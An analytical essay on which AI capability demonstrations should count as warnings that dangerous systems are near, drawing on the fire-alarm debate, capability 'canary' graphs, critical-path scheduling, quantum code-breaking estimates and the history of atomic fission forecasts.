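# Which AI capability demonstrations should count as signals that dangerous systems are near

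## What a warning demonstration is and what it has to do

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI systems for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. When a system succeeds at such a task for the first time, observers have to judge how much closer the harm is. The success may mean that the last serious obstacle is gone, that the task was easier than people thought, or that a harder obstacle remains. Some researchers have tried to reduce the guesswork by naming in advance the results that should count as warnings, but others doubt that this is possible.

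A virology test from 2025 is a typical warning demonstration. Each question describes a failed laboratory experiment with a virus and asks for the most likely cause. Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found a similar two-to-one gap on the text-only questions. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the test, told Chow that the results were worrying because lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts at biological weapons failed.

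Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, wrote that experts had long counted on tacit knowledge (hands-on skill that people cannot fully put into words) to keep biological weapons out of reach, and that this reassurance was now "crumbling". By contrast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions do not give a novice laboratory skill, whether they come from an AI or elsewhere, and that much of the difficulty lies in joining many stages of production into a working weapon. Both sides can accept the AI models' scores and still disagree about what had been stopping people from making these weapons.

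### Terms

A dangerous capability in AI is an ability that would let a system, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as dangerous capabilities, along with psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. For a toddler who lives beside a busy road, the equivalent is being able to get onto the road alone. To do that, the child has to reach the front door, undo a latch at an adult's shoulder height and pull open a heavy door.

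A demonstration is a public or documented case of a system doing a task for the first time, under stated conditions. Suppose the system is a child who pushes a chair to the door, climbs up and touches the latch for the first time. The record should say whether the child moved the chair or found it already by the door, because that affects what the demonstration shows. A milestone is a result that people specify in advance so that everyone can agree whether it has happened. "The child undoes the latch without help" would be a milestone if the parents had settled on it beforehand. Touching the latch was a demonstration but not a milestone, because nobody had specified it in advance.

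The latch is the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would bring the outcome closer, while easing the others would change little. A toddler who learns to run is no closer to reaching the road while the latch holds. The binding constraint can also change, since once the child can work the latch, the weight of the door may be what keeps the child in.

Lag is the time from a first demonstration to a stated later stage, for example from the first time the child undoes the latch to the week when the child does it every day. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm, and the parents need enough of it to get a locksmith in.

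### What a first success leaves open

A first success shows only that someone or something can do the task. It doesn't show whether they can do it reliably and with little effort, or whether the people or systems of concern can do it. A toddler who undoes the front door latch once, after ten minutes of fumbling, has shown that it is possible. If a five-year-old cousin opens the door every time, the parents know that a child can do it reliably. But the cousin knows to stay off the road, so they have learned little about the danger to the toddler, unless the cousin starts opening the door for the toddler.

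People often confuse these questions when they discuss AI. On the virology test, o3 answered more than half of the questions wrong. An expert might still gain a good deal from such an adviser, but a novice would have more trouble because, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out, someone without training cannot tell the sound advice from the errors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article also describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff had extensive protocols and samples but still needed five years, three of them to adapt the process to the new site. They made progress only after a team from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. It is uncertain how far this case applies to a small group using AI. Such a group might aim for much less than a Soviet production plant did, but it would also have far fewer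 resources, and the staff at Stepnogorsk had nothing like a current AI system to consult.

The same confusion affects forecasts of AI in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, was 69 years later, in 2116.

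### Near compared with what

Whether a danger is near depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the locksmith can come in 14 days and the parents take 3 days to notice the problem and agree on what to do. If toddlers usually need about 30 days to get from touching a latch to undoing it, the chair episode leaves 13 days to spare. If they usually need a week, the same episode is a true warning but comes too late for a new lock. In general, a warning is useful for a given response only when the lead time L is greater than D + R, where D is the time it takes to recognize the warning and decide what to do, and R is the time it takes to carry out the response.

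For AI, D and R can both be long. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, then identifies and assesses possible responses, then puts them in place and measures whether they work. Some AI companies already define nearness by their own schedules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to set an "alert threshold" that flags when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. That interval is sensible for a company deciding when to test again or add safeguards, but it is probably too short for a legislature or for anyone who has to build up medical stockpiles. A government may need to treat a danger two years away as near even if the company does not.

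### The argument that no alarm will sound

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room, then let what looked like smoke in through a vent. By Yudkowsky's account, which Grace (2021) quotes and partly disputes, five of eight groups of three students neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time.

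In Yudkowsky's explanation, people in a group hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then see that the others look calm and conclude that there is no danger. Visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than an alarm, since most alarms go off without a fire, but an alarm gets people out of the room because it creates common knowledge that it is acceptable to act. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

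Yudkowsky expected evidence that AGI was approaching, but no clear signal that it was near. One reason is that people are unsure how much intelligence a given task takes, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. A skeptic can then reply that the latest result only shows the task was easy, which is largely how Yudkowsky read the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion. He also thought that nobody knows how many more insights AGI requires, and that solving one problem does not reveal how many remain. He expected the signs that prominent researchers said would persuade them, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, to appear at about the same time as AGI. He concluded that people who put off safety work until a clear sign appears will start too late to help much.

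Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, tentatively accepts that fear of looking foolish suppresses caution, but doubts that alarms are what usually overcomes it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. Much of Grace's other evidence that people ignore alarms comes from videos and tweets, which can't show how common this is. The historical cases seem to be stronger evidence. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people and grew, despite opposition from other scientists, until researchers met at the Asilomar conference to discuss the risks. National bans on ozone-depleting chemicals followed a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had presumably been worried and investigating before that. Grace knows of no single event in either case that suddenly made caution respectable.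 These examples come from memory and brief reading rather than a systematic sample, but they are enough to show that societies sometimes act on ambiguous evidence.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone far from any emergency decides how much smoke will trigger the alarm and what the occupants must then do, and risks no embarrassment by being cautious. Public health has a similar system in the International Health Regulations. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), they require countries to escalate signals by fixed deadlines, which creates common knowledge while the facts are still uncertain. The same paper says AI is harder to fit into such a scheme because its uses have fuzzy boundaries and many of the thresholds are arbitrary.

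This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, because institutions can agree to act on a signal without agreeing on everything it proves. But their agreement can't connect the signal to the danger, and for AGI that connection is what people dispute.

### Why specific dangers may be different

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds miners once carried to detect bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes his candidates: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and conversational systems that can answer complex queries. All three were meant as signs of general intelligence, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to them. Conversational systems that answer complex queries are now in everyday use, but their arrival did not create the agreement about danger that a fire alarm is supposed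 to create.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) give a better reason to think that precursors can be identified. They argue that capabilities tend to arrive in sequence and that some unlock many others, so experts who map which capabilities depend on which should be able to pick out the ones to watch. They applied the method, which they called a prototype, to high-level machine intelligence and to harm that language models might do to democratic politics. Users of the method have to choose the event they are worried about before they start.

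That requirement is easier to meet for a biological weapon than for AGI. People have built biological weapons, so the stages are known: selecting an agent, producing it, scaling up, stabilizing it, testing it and spreading it. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can check a proposed list of its stages against a finished example. With a specific danger, experts can disagree about a particular stage, as Moulange and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley do about tacit knowledge, and an experiment could in principle show who is closer to the truth. They may still pick the wrong obstacle, as scientists have done before, and an AI system might open a route that no past program took. The reply to Yudkowsky therefore makes useful precursors plausible for some dangers but leaves open whether anyone has found them.

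### What a good signal has to do

A useful signal must come early enough for some response. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their approach assumes a time lag between milestones, and that achieving one capability could sometimes lead to very rapid progress on the next. This is a problem because the milestones that many others depend on are the most informative to watch, but may also leave the least time to respond.

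A warning demonstration must also be specific about the harm and the obstacle that has weakened. For example, showing that people without laboratory training complete a particular procedure with an AI system's help, and fail without it, identifies the obstacle and suggests who should respond. A general claim that AI is getting better at biology is too vague to act on.

People with different views should be able to check whether the signal has occurred. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long forecasts if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The software trigger could become a fair test once someone specifies the projects and the standard of success. The research trigger is much harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as substantial automation, and the companies hold the relevant records.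 Checking that a signal has not occurred is harder still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has the capability than failing is that it lacks it.

Finally, the signal should seldom occur when there is no danger. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory many times in quick succession and being fairly unconcerned about fire by the last. False alarms waste effort and also teach people to stay put. But earlier signals tend to be false more often. A toddler may rattle the door handle every day for a year without getting out, while one who has undone the latch may be on the road that afternoon. Pushing a chair to the door falls somewhere between, and whether the parents should act on it depends partly on how much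 trouble the response would be. Thin evidence is enough to justify moving the chair, but probably not replacing the door.

The virology result is easy to check, since anyone can compare two scores. Whether it is specific to the obstacle that matters, and how often a model would score that well without bringing anyone closer to building a weapon, depends on the disputed role of tacit knowledge. A written test cannot settle that dispute, but an experiment that put novices in a laboratory, some with an AI system and some with only the internet, would give better evidence.

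## Mapping the steps to the harm and finding the binding constraint

A laboratory experiment can show whether an AI system helps novices complete a procedure they previously couldn't. How much closer this help brings the harm depends on how long the other steps take, which of them must wait for this one, and how often people fail at them. Engineers worked out how to handle the timing in the 1950s, for building chemical plants.

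### The critical path

Kelley and Walker developed a scheduling method for the chemical company DuPont and described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). They first called the longest chain of dependent jobs the "main chain", according to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989). The name "critical path" came from the team behind a similar system for the US Navy.

The planner lists every job and asks what must come immediately before it, what comes immediately after, and what can go on at the same time. Each job then gets an estimated duration. Working forward from the start, the planner computes

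earliest finish = the job's duration + the largest earliest finish among the jobs it needs.

The project's length is the largest earliest finish on the list. Working backward from that date gives each job's latest finish, which is the latest it can end without delaying the project. Slack, which Kelley and Walker called float, is the latest finish minus the earliest finish. A job with no slack is critical, so any delay to it delays the project by the same amount.

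Suppose a group is trying to make and use a weapon and has four steps left. Learning how to make it takes 6 months, and getting the materials takes 18. Production takes 12 months and needs both. Preparing the means of delivery takes 9 months and needs only the knowledge.

| Step | Needs | Months | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | nothing | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
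| Materials | nothing | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Production | knowledge and materials | 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Delivery | knowledge | 9 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The project takes 30 months, and the critical path runs through materials and production. If an AI system supplied all the knowledge on the first day, the project would still take 30 months, because production can't start without the materials. Cutting the materials step from 18 months to 3 would shorten the project by only 12 months, because production couldn't start until the group had the knowledge in month 6. The critical path would then run through knowledge and production, and the project would end in month 18.

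After that change, instant knowledge would save 3 months, because production could start in month 3 and end in month 15. So the same demonstration can be irrelevant one year and important the next, even if the AI system hasn't changed. At the 1959 conference, Walker told a Boeing engineer who had asked a question that compressing a schedule adds critical paths. The same effect limits what a research project gains when machines speed up only some of its work.

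Kelley and Walker's first full test of their method, on a $10 million chemical plant, suggests that experienced people can't always spot the critical steps without calculation. DuPont's regular schedulers had made their own list of critical deliveries. The test team put all 156 design and delivery requirements into the calculation and found that only seven were critical, three of which were missing from the schedulers' list. About 10% of all the jobs were critical. At another DuPont plant, the method cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis. These results come from the method's inventors, but the schedulers were working on a familiar kind of project with known steps, and someone mapping the way to a harm that has never happened has less to go on.

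The durations would also be much less certain, and Kelley and Walker did not solve that problem. They did notice that using average durations makes projects look shorter than they are. Suppose two steps run side by side, each independently equally likely to take 6 months or 18, and the next step needs both. Each averages 12 months, but three times in four at least one takes 18, so the average wait is 15 months. A forecaster who uses averages will therefore tend to expect the harm too soon, at least when there is only one way to cause it.

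### When steps can fail

The critical path method assumes that every step eventually succeeds. For a small group attempting something difficult, failure may be a bigger obstacle than delay. The simplest model multiplies the chances of success:

P(overall) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where each p is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones went well. Say the group has a 0.9 chance of acquiring the knowledge, 0.8 of getting the materials and 0.05 of making production work. Its overall chance is 3.6%. If it became certain to get the materials, the overall chance would rise to 4.5%, which is 1.25 times as high. If production went from 0.05 to 0.5, the overall chance would be 36%, ten times as high.

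Making a step certain to succeed multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/p, where p is the step's original chance of success, so the largest possible gains are at the steps where people usually fail. These aren't necessarily the slowest steps. In this example, the materials step takes the most time but people rarely fail at it, so help with materials would make success come much sooner but only slightly more likely.

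The model also shows how two people can agree about the present danger but disagree widely about how much a demonstration matters. A second observer might think that knowledge is the hard part, with a success rate of 0.05, and that production has a success rate of 0.9. Both observers would put the group's overall chance of success at 3.6%. If an AI system then made the knowledge step certain to succeed, the observer who worries about production would raise the estimate to 4%, and the one who worries about knowledge would raise it to 72%. The dispute over tacit knowledge in biology is similar.

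A low success rate matters less if a group can quickly try again without using up scarce materials. A group with a 5% chance per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts. If each attempt takes a week, production is hardly an obstacle, but if each uses up 18 months' worth of materials, it remains a severe one. But the attempts may not be independent. A group that misunderstands the procedure will keep making the same mistake, and an adviser who can find the mistake might help it more than extra attempts would. An AI system's skill at troubleshooting could therefore matter more than the knowledge it supplies at the start.

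### Alternative routes

While planning their first test case, a small mixing plant, Walker and a colleague found that a reactor was too big for the opening on the second floor. According to Kelley and colleagues, they considered leaving a hole in the wall, then decided to install the reactor before putting on the roof. The small opening would have stopped anyone who assumed the usual order of work. The final plan doesn't show it as an obstacle, because a project diagram shows only the route the planners chose.

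Planners can leave out the other routes because they decide which one to take, but a forecaster trying to anticipate someone else's project has to consider them. In the weapon example, suppose a substitute material takes only 4 months to get but slows production to 20 months. Production on this route starts in month 6, once the group has the knowledge, and ends in month 26. The harm is now possible four months sooner than before, but observers whose milestone was a faster way to get the original material would still be waiting for it.

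When every step is necessary, the slowest one determines the timing, but when there are alternative routes, the fastest one does. Using averages therefore causes opposite errors in the two cases. If two alternative routes are independent and each equally likely to take 6 or 18 months, each averages 12 months, but the first to finish averages only 9. A forecaster who carefully estimates one route and ignores the others will tend to expect the harm too late.

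Alternative routes can also make a demonstration less alarming than it looks. If an AI system makes an unreliable route succeed ten times as often, but an easier route was already available, the danger has barely changed. It is safest to treat an obstacle as binding when every known route to the harm passes through it, as every atomic bomb design requires fissile material. Even then, there may be a route around it that nobody has thought of.

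### Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries

For AI in general, there is no finished project to copy the steps from, so *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) started with interviews of 25 experts: nine in machine learning, five computer scientists specializing in AI, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The event to anticipate was "high-level machine intelligence", an AI system that performs like an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks.

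Few people have any expertise in listing the steps to this goal, so the interviewers instead asked what the experts thought deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the basis of current AI) would never be able to do, and what limitations others had overlooked. They then turned each limitation into a capability still to be achieved. The list has 34 entries, from grammar and mathematical reasoning to common sense and conscious perception. Some overlap because Cremer and Whittlestone kept the experts' own wording.

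Cremer and Whittlestone then drew a graph with arrows between capabilities. An arrow means that progress on the first capability makes progress on the second more likely, not that the first is strictly required. For instance, they guessed that forming abstract concepts helps a system reason about things it cannot observe, which helps it reason about causes. In the full method, groups of experts would draw and argue over the graph, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew this one alone and called it far from definitive. They picked as canaries the capabilities with the most outgoing arrows. In 2020 these were symbol-like representations (discrete, reusable internal concepts) and flexible memory (the ability to store knowledge and reuse or revise it later). In 2021 they added "positing unobservables", such as recognizing someone's intentions.

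Counting the arrows that leave a step shows how many other steps might start to advance after a breakthrough. That is useful if the worry is sudden progress on many fronts, but it doesn't identify the binding constraint or give a date. In the weapon example, knowledge has two outgoing arrows, to production and to delivery, while materials have only one. Knowledge would therefore be the canary, yet supplying it instantly saves no time. The 2021 paper also allows a canary to be a bottleneck that no alternative pathway gets around. That is much closer to a binding constraint, but the paper still picks its three canaries by counting arrows.

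### The canaries in 2026

Several of the 34 capabilities are now routine. Current AI systems write grammatical text, follow long documents and answer open-ended questions about pictures. They can also do mathematical reasoning, which the list defines as developing and searching for proofs and following logical deduction. For example, in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents formalized a quantum attack on a standard encryption scheme in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

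On the 2020 graph, grammar and mathematical reasoning both depended on symbol-like representations. Neural networks may have formed such representations during training, or they may have found another way to do the same things. Either way, it is hard to see how this canary could have given a warning, because it was harder to observe than the abilities it was supposed to predict. Finding out what representations a network has requires studying its internals, while anyone can see that it writes good sentences.

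The evidence on flexible memory is more mixed. AI agents can save notes, search them later and correct them, which fits the description fairly well. But the underlying network usually stays fixed after training, so what an agent learns while working lasts only as long as its notes. Of the capabilities downstream of flexible memory in the graph, AI systems seem to have analogical reasoning, but they have continual learning only in this limited sense. This is roughly what we would expect from the graph if flexible memory is half finished, but we would also expect it if analogical reasoning never needed flexible memory.

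Choosing between these readings is hard because the list doesn't include tests for the capabilities, which also means that none of the 34 is a milestone in the strict sense. The endpoint, high-level machine intelligence, has the same problem. Today's systems beat the average adult on many written tests and do worse at other things, so whether they already qualify depends on which "key cognitive measures" one picks. This is weak evidence against the method, since two people drew the graph as an illustration, but it does suggest that anyone who tries this again should write a test for each capability before drawing arrows.

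A narrower event might work better, such as the manipulation of voters, which Cremer and Whittlestone use as another illustration. They suggested interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. For the sake of the example, they assumed the obstacle was that social media bots could not hold a convincing conversation. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. If elections have not become much easier to swing, the binding constraint was something else, perhaps getting voters' attention or changing their minds. We could learn this only because the example names a specific harm and a specific obstacle.

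### Code-breaking quantum computers

Quantum computing should be a much easier case. RSA encryption, which protects a great deal of internet traffic, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do this efficiently. Engineers have therefore known for three decades what the machine has to do, and can calculate how large and reliable it must be. The formalization in Lean builds on one such calculation for RSA-2048, a common version that uses a 2048-bit number. By that calculation, breaking RSA-2048 would take about 6,190 error-free qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, the logical operations that use most of the computing resources.

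But a calculation like this shows only that a machine of a certain size would be enough, not that a smaller one would fail, and researchers have kept lowering the estimate. Real qubits make errors, so a computer needs many physical qubits to imitate one error-free "logical" qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, brought this down to less than a million, with a running time of under a week. Both estimates make the same assumptions about the hardware, including one error per thousand gates.

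Much of the reduction came from using fewer logical qubits than many researchers had thought possible. They widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number needed at least n logical qubits, because the computer had to hold numbers of that length while it worked. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces, with slightly more than n/2. Their version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, roughly a thousand times as many as the 2019 design, so the saving in qubits didn't seem worth the extra gates. Gidney cut the gate count to 6.5 billion and combined the idea with denser storage for idle qubits. His design uses 430 physical qubits for each of 1,280 idle logical qubits, 1,352 for each of 131 active ones, and another 170,352 for the area that does the computing. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounded up to a million for safety.

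Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits another tenfold without changing the assumptions about hardware, and so far that has held. The method in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) still needs 997,192 physical qubits on Gidney's model, though it cuts the running time to 2.7 days. Different hardware can need far fewer. The design in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) uses atoms as qubits and needs about half as many. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a requirement of about 23,000 "cat qubits" and a running time of 3.14 days. Cat qubits are a superconducting type designed to make one of the two main kinds of error extremely rare. The 23,000 estimate assumes that this error happens about once a century. If it happened about once an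 hour, the requirement would be 45,000.

These are all estimates for machines that nobody has built, and the number of qubits is only part of the requirement. Sharma and Lau estimate that one compact design using atoms would take about 25 years to factor a single number, which is too slow for most secrets. A lower gate count doesn't always mean a faster computation either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to search for circuits with fewer gates and got the count below a billion. But when Sharma and Lau, who also worked with AI agents, compared their own circuits, the one with the fewest gates took 25.9 hours and another with slightly more took 16.2. The slower circuit spent far less time on addition but far more on looking up values in tables, so the lookups had become the binding constraint.

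A milestone of "a quantum computer with 20 million qubits", set in 2019, would have been at least twenty times too high. The gap between current machines and a dangerous one shrinks both when machines grow and when the requirement falls. If machines grow tenfold while the requirement falls twentyfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 200, but someone who watches only the machines will see a tenfold change. Gidney does not expect a large enough computer by 2030, but would rather security not depend on slow progress. Gidney therefore supports a draft US government plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and prohibit it after 2035.

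A milestone can allow for some of this if it is a task rather than a machine size. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate benchmark, a smaller code-breaking problem that would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Solving it would show that the error correction, arithmetic and control system work together, regardless of that year's estimate for RSA-2048. The amount of warning would depend on how quickly the builders could then make a machine three or four times the size.

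## How well people at the time picked the breakthrough that mattered

Nobody can check yet whether the people forecasting quantum code-breaking are watching the right obstacle. Once a technology exists, we can compare what people wrote beforehand with what held it up. The atomic bomb is an unusually useful case because physicists argued for four decades about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms, and several named the obstacle they had in mind.

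### Atomic energy before 1939

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects arguments about atomic energy from lectures, letters and newspapers. As early as 1903, the chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might lack only a detonator. Most physicists came to agree that atoms contained the energy but disagreed about whether anyone could release it.

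Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, gave the most famous answer in September 1933. He told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". His reason was that splitting atoms took far more energy than it released. A year earlier, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used nearly six million times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, saw the same obstacle and called it "purely a matter of marksmanship".

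Two days after the speech, the Otago Daily Times reported in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) that experiments had proved the hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. It left out Rutherford's qualification that he was talking about present means. But according to another record of the speech, he added that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy to any commercial extent. His qualified statement was true in 1933 and his prediction was false, so whether he was right depends on which of the two is assessed.

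Badash and colleagues record several more judgements from the next five years:

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Lev Landau, physicist | Charged particles look hopeless, but a neutron reaction that released more neutrons would be enough |
| December 1934 | Albert Einstein | Efforts to release the energy are fruitless, according to a newspaper headline |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie, physicist | Researchers will learn to set off explosive nuclear chain reactions |
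| 1935 | Arthur Eddington, astrophysicist | Practical use is an idle dream, though an ominous one |
| January 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | The goal gets more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions advances |
| January 1936 | Rutherford | Slow neutrons might work if someone found a cheap and plentiful source |
| Just before the discovery of fission | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | Possible, but unattainable in practice because accelerators are so inefficient |

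Landau had correctly identified the milestone as a reaction that released neutrons as it used them up. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, because neutrons carry no charge, but by 1936 Rutherford had recognized that producing them took too much energy. The reaction Landau described would supply its own.

The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the autumn of 1933, while walking in London and brooding over Rutherford's remark. If each split causes, on average, k further splits, then a single split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth round. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the eightieth round alone would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would have to aim the neutrons or supply each one. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

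Szilard understood the obstacle to a nuclear chain reaction best, but he didn't know which element would sustain one. Beryllium looked promising because published masses suggested that it could break up and release a neutron, but the figure for helium was wrong. Szilard then wanted to test every element in turn but couldn't raise the £2,000 he needed. In the last days of December 1938, after a later candidate, indium, had also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin had found the evidence that uranium would work. Szilard learned of it in January and cabled London to disregard the letter.

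### Missed signals

Physicists had probably been splitting uranium for more than four years by then. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding it with neutrons in 1934 and thought they were making new, heavier elements. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, the thin sheet Fermi put over the uranium to block ordinary radiation also stopped the fragments that would have revealed the splitting. In Zurich, Paul Scherrer detected such fragments from thorium but concluded that the Geiger counter was faulty. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that Fermi's uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but few took the idea seriously. So a demonstration can give no warning if the people running it expect to see something else.

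The signals people did notice were often the wrong ones. Rutherford's laboratory announced two breakthroughs in 1932, the splitting of lithium by machine and James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron. The development of atomic energy depended on the neutron, but Badash and colleagues think that hopes and fears of atomic energy may have peaked with the lithium experiment, which prompted newspaper talk of abolishing manual labor.

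### Fission and the doubts of 1939

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had stretched like a drop of liquid and broken in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Frisch confirmed this by experiment on January 13, 1939. When Bohr heard the explanation, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible. He saw the evidence a few hours later, and within minutes he was suggesting that fission should release neutrons.

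The important question was whether a split released enough neutrons to cause more splits. The energy of a single split, though impressive, had never been the main obstacle. John Dunning at Columbia University saw the importance of the neutrons at once. The laboratory notebook entry for January 26, the day after his group had also detected fission, records that secondary neutrons were "highly important" and would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. The neutron count was a good milestone because it was a single measurable quantity that several laboratories could check. By April, experiments in Paris and New York had found an average of 2 or 3.5 neutrons per fission, depending on the experiment. The correct figure is about 2.5.

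Fermi, by then also at Columbia, had been skeptical. Szilard later recalled that Fermi's first reaction to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi called it a remote possibility and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. One event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, and nobody had yet counted the neutrons that fission releases, though the exchange is often told as a misjudgement by Fermi. Rabi objected to treating a 10% chance of disaster as something to ignore.

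Frisch had a different reason for doubt. Uranium deposits had not blown themselves up, so he inferred that fission released too few neutrons for a chain reaction. He was wrong because natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, a form, or isotope, that absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, a lighter isotope that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. Experiments confirmed this a year later.

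Bohr's suggestion changed the main obstacle to an explosion, which now seemed to require nearly pure uranium-235. No chemical process could extract it, because isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The physicist Edward Teller remembered Bohr saying in 1939 that it could never be done without turning the United States into one huge factory. Many physicists seem to have been similarly relaxed. Badash and colleagues conclude that they expected any weapon to be the work of the next generation.

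### What set the date of the bomb

In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, made the estimate that changed officials' minds. Earlier estimates had assumed a bomb would use natural uranium and would need tons of it. Frisch and Peierls calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need.

Fission releases neutrons throughout a sphere of uranium, but they escape only through its surface. A bigger sphere has less surface relative to its volume, so above some critical size it loses few enough neutrons for the reaction to grow. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams and suggested a bomb of 1 kilogram. Separating that much uranium-235 seemed to require a large factory rather than the resources of a whole country.

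Frisch and Peierls's estimate was far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms, and the bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. They had assumed much too high a value for the fission cross-section, which measures how readily a neutron causes fission. The calculation is very sensitive to this value. For a given density, the critical radius is inversely proportional to it, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so assuming double the true value makes the answer eight times too small. But they were right about what to calculate, and right that the mass was far less than the tons people had in mind. As with the quantum computers, the danger came closer because the estimated requirement fell, before anyone had built anything.

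By 1941 a British government committee had raised the estimate to about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) and reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The material wasn't ready until July 1945, largely because separation was so slow. In one method, gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas seeps through a porous barrier and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The molecules weigh 349 and 352 units, so each stage multiplies the ratio of light to heavy by at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Going from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 means multiplying that ratio by nearly 1,300, which would take about 1,700 stages in a row even with perfect equipment.

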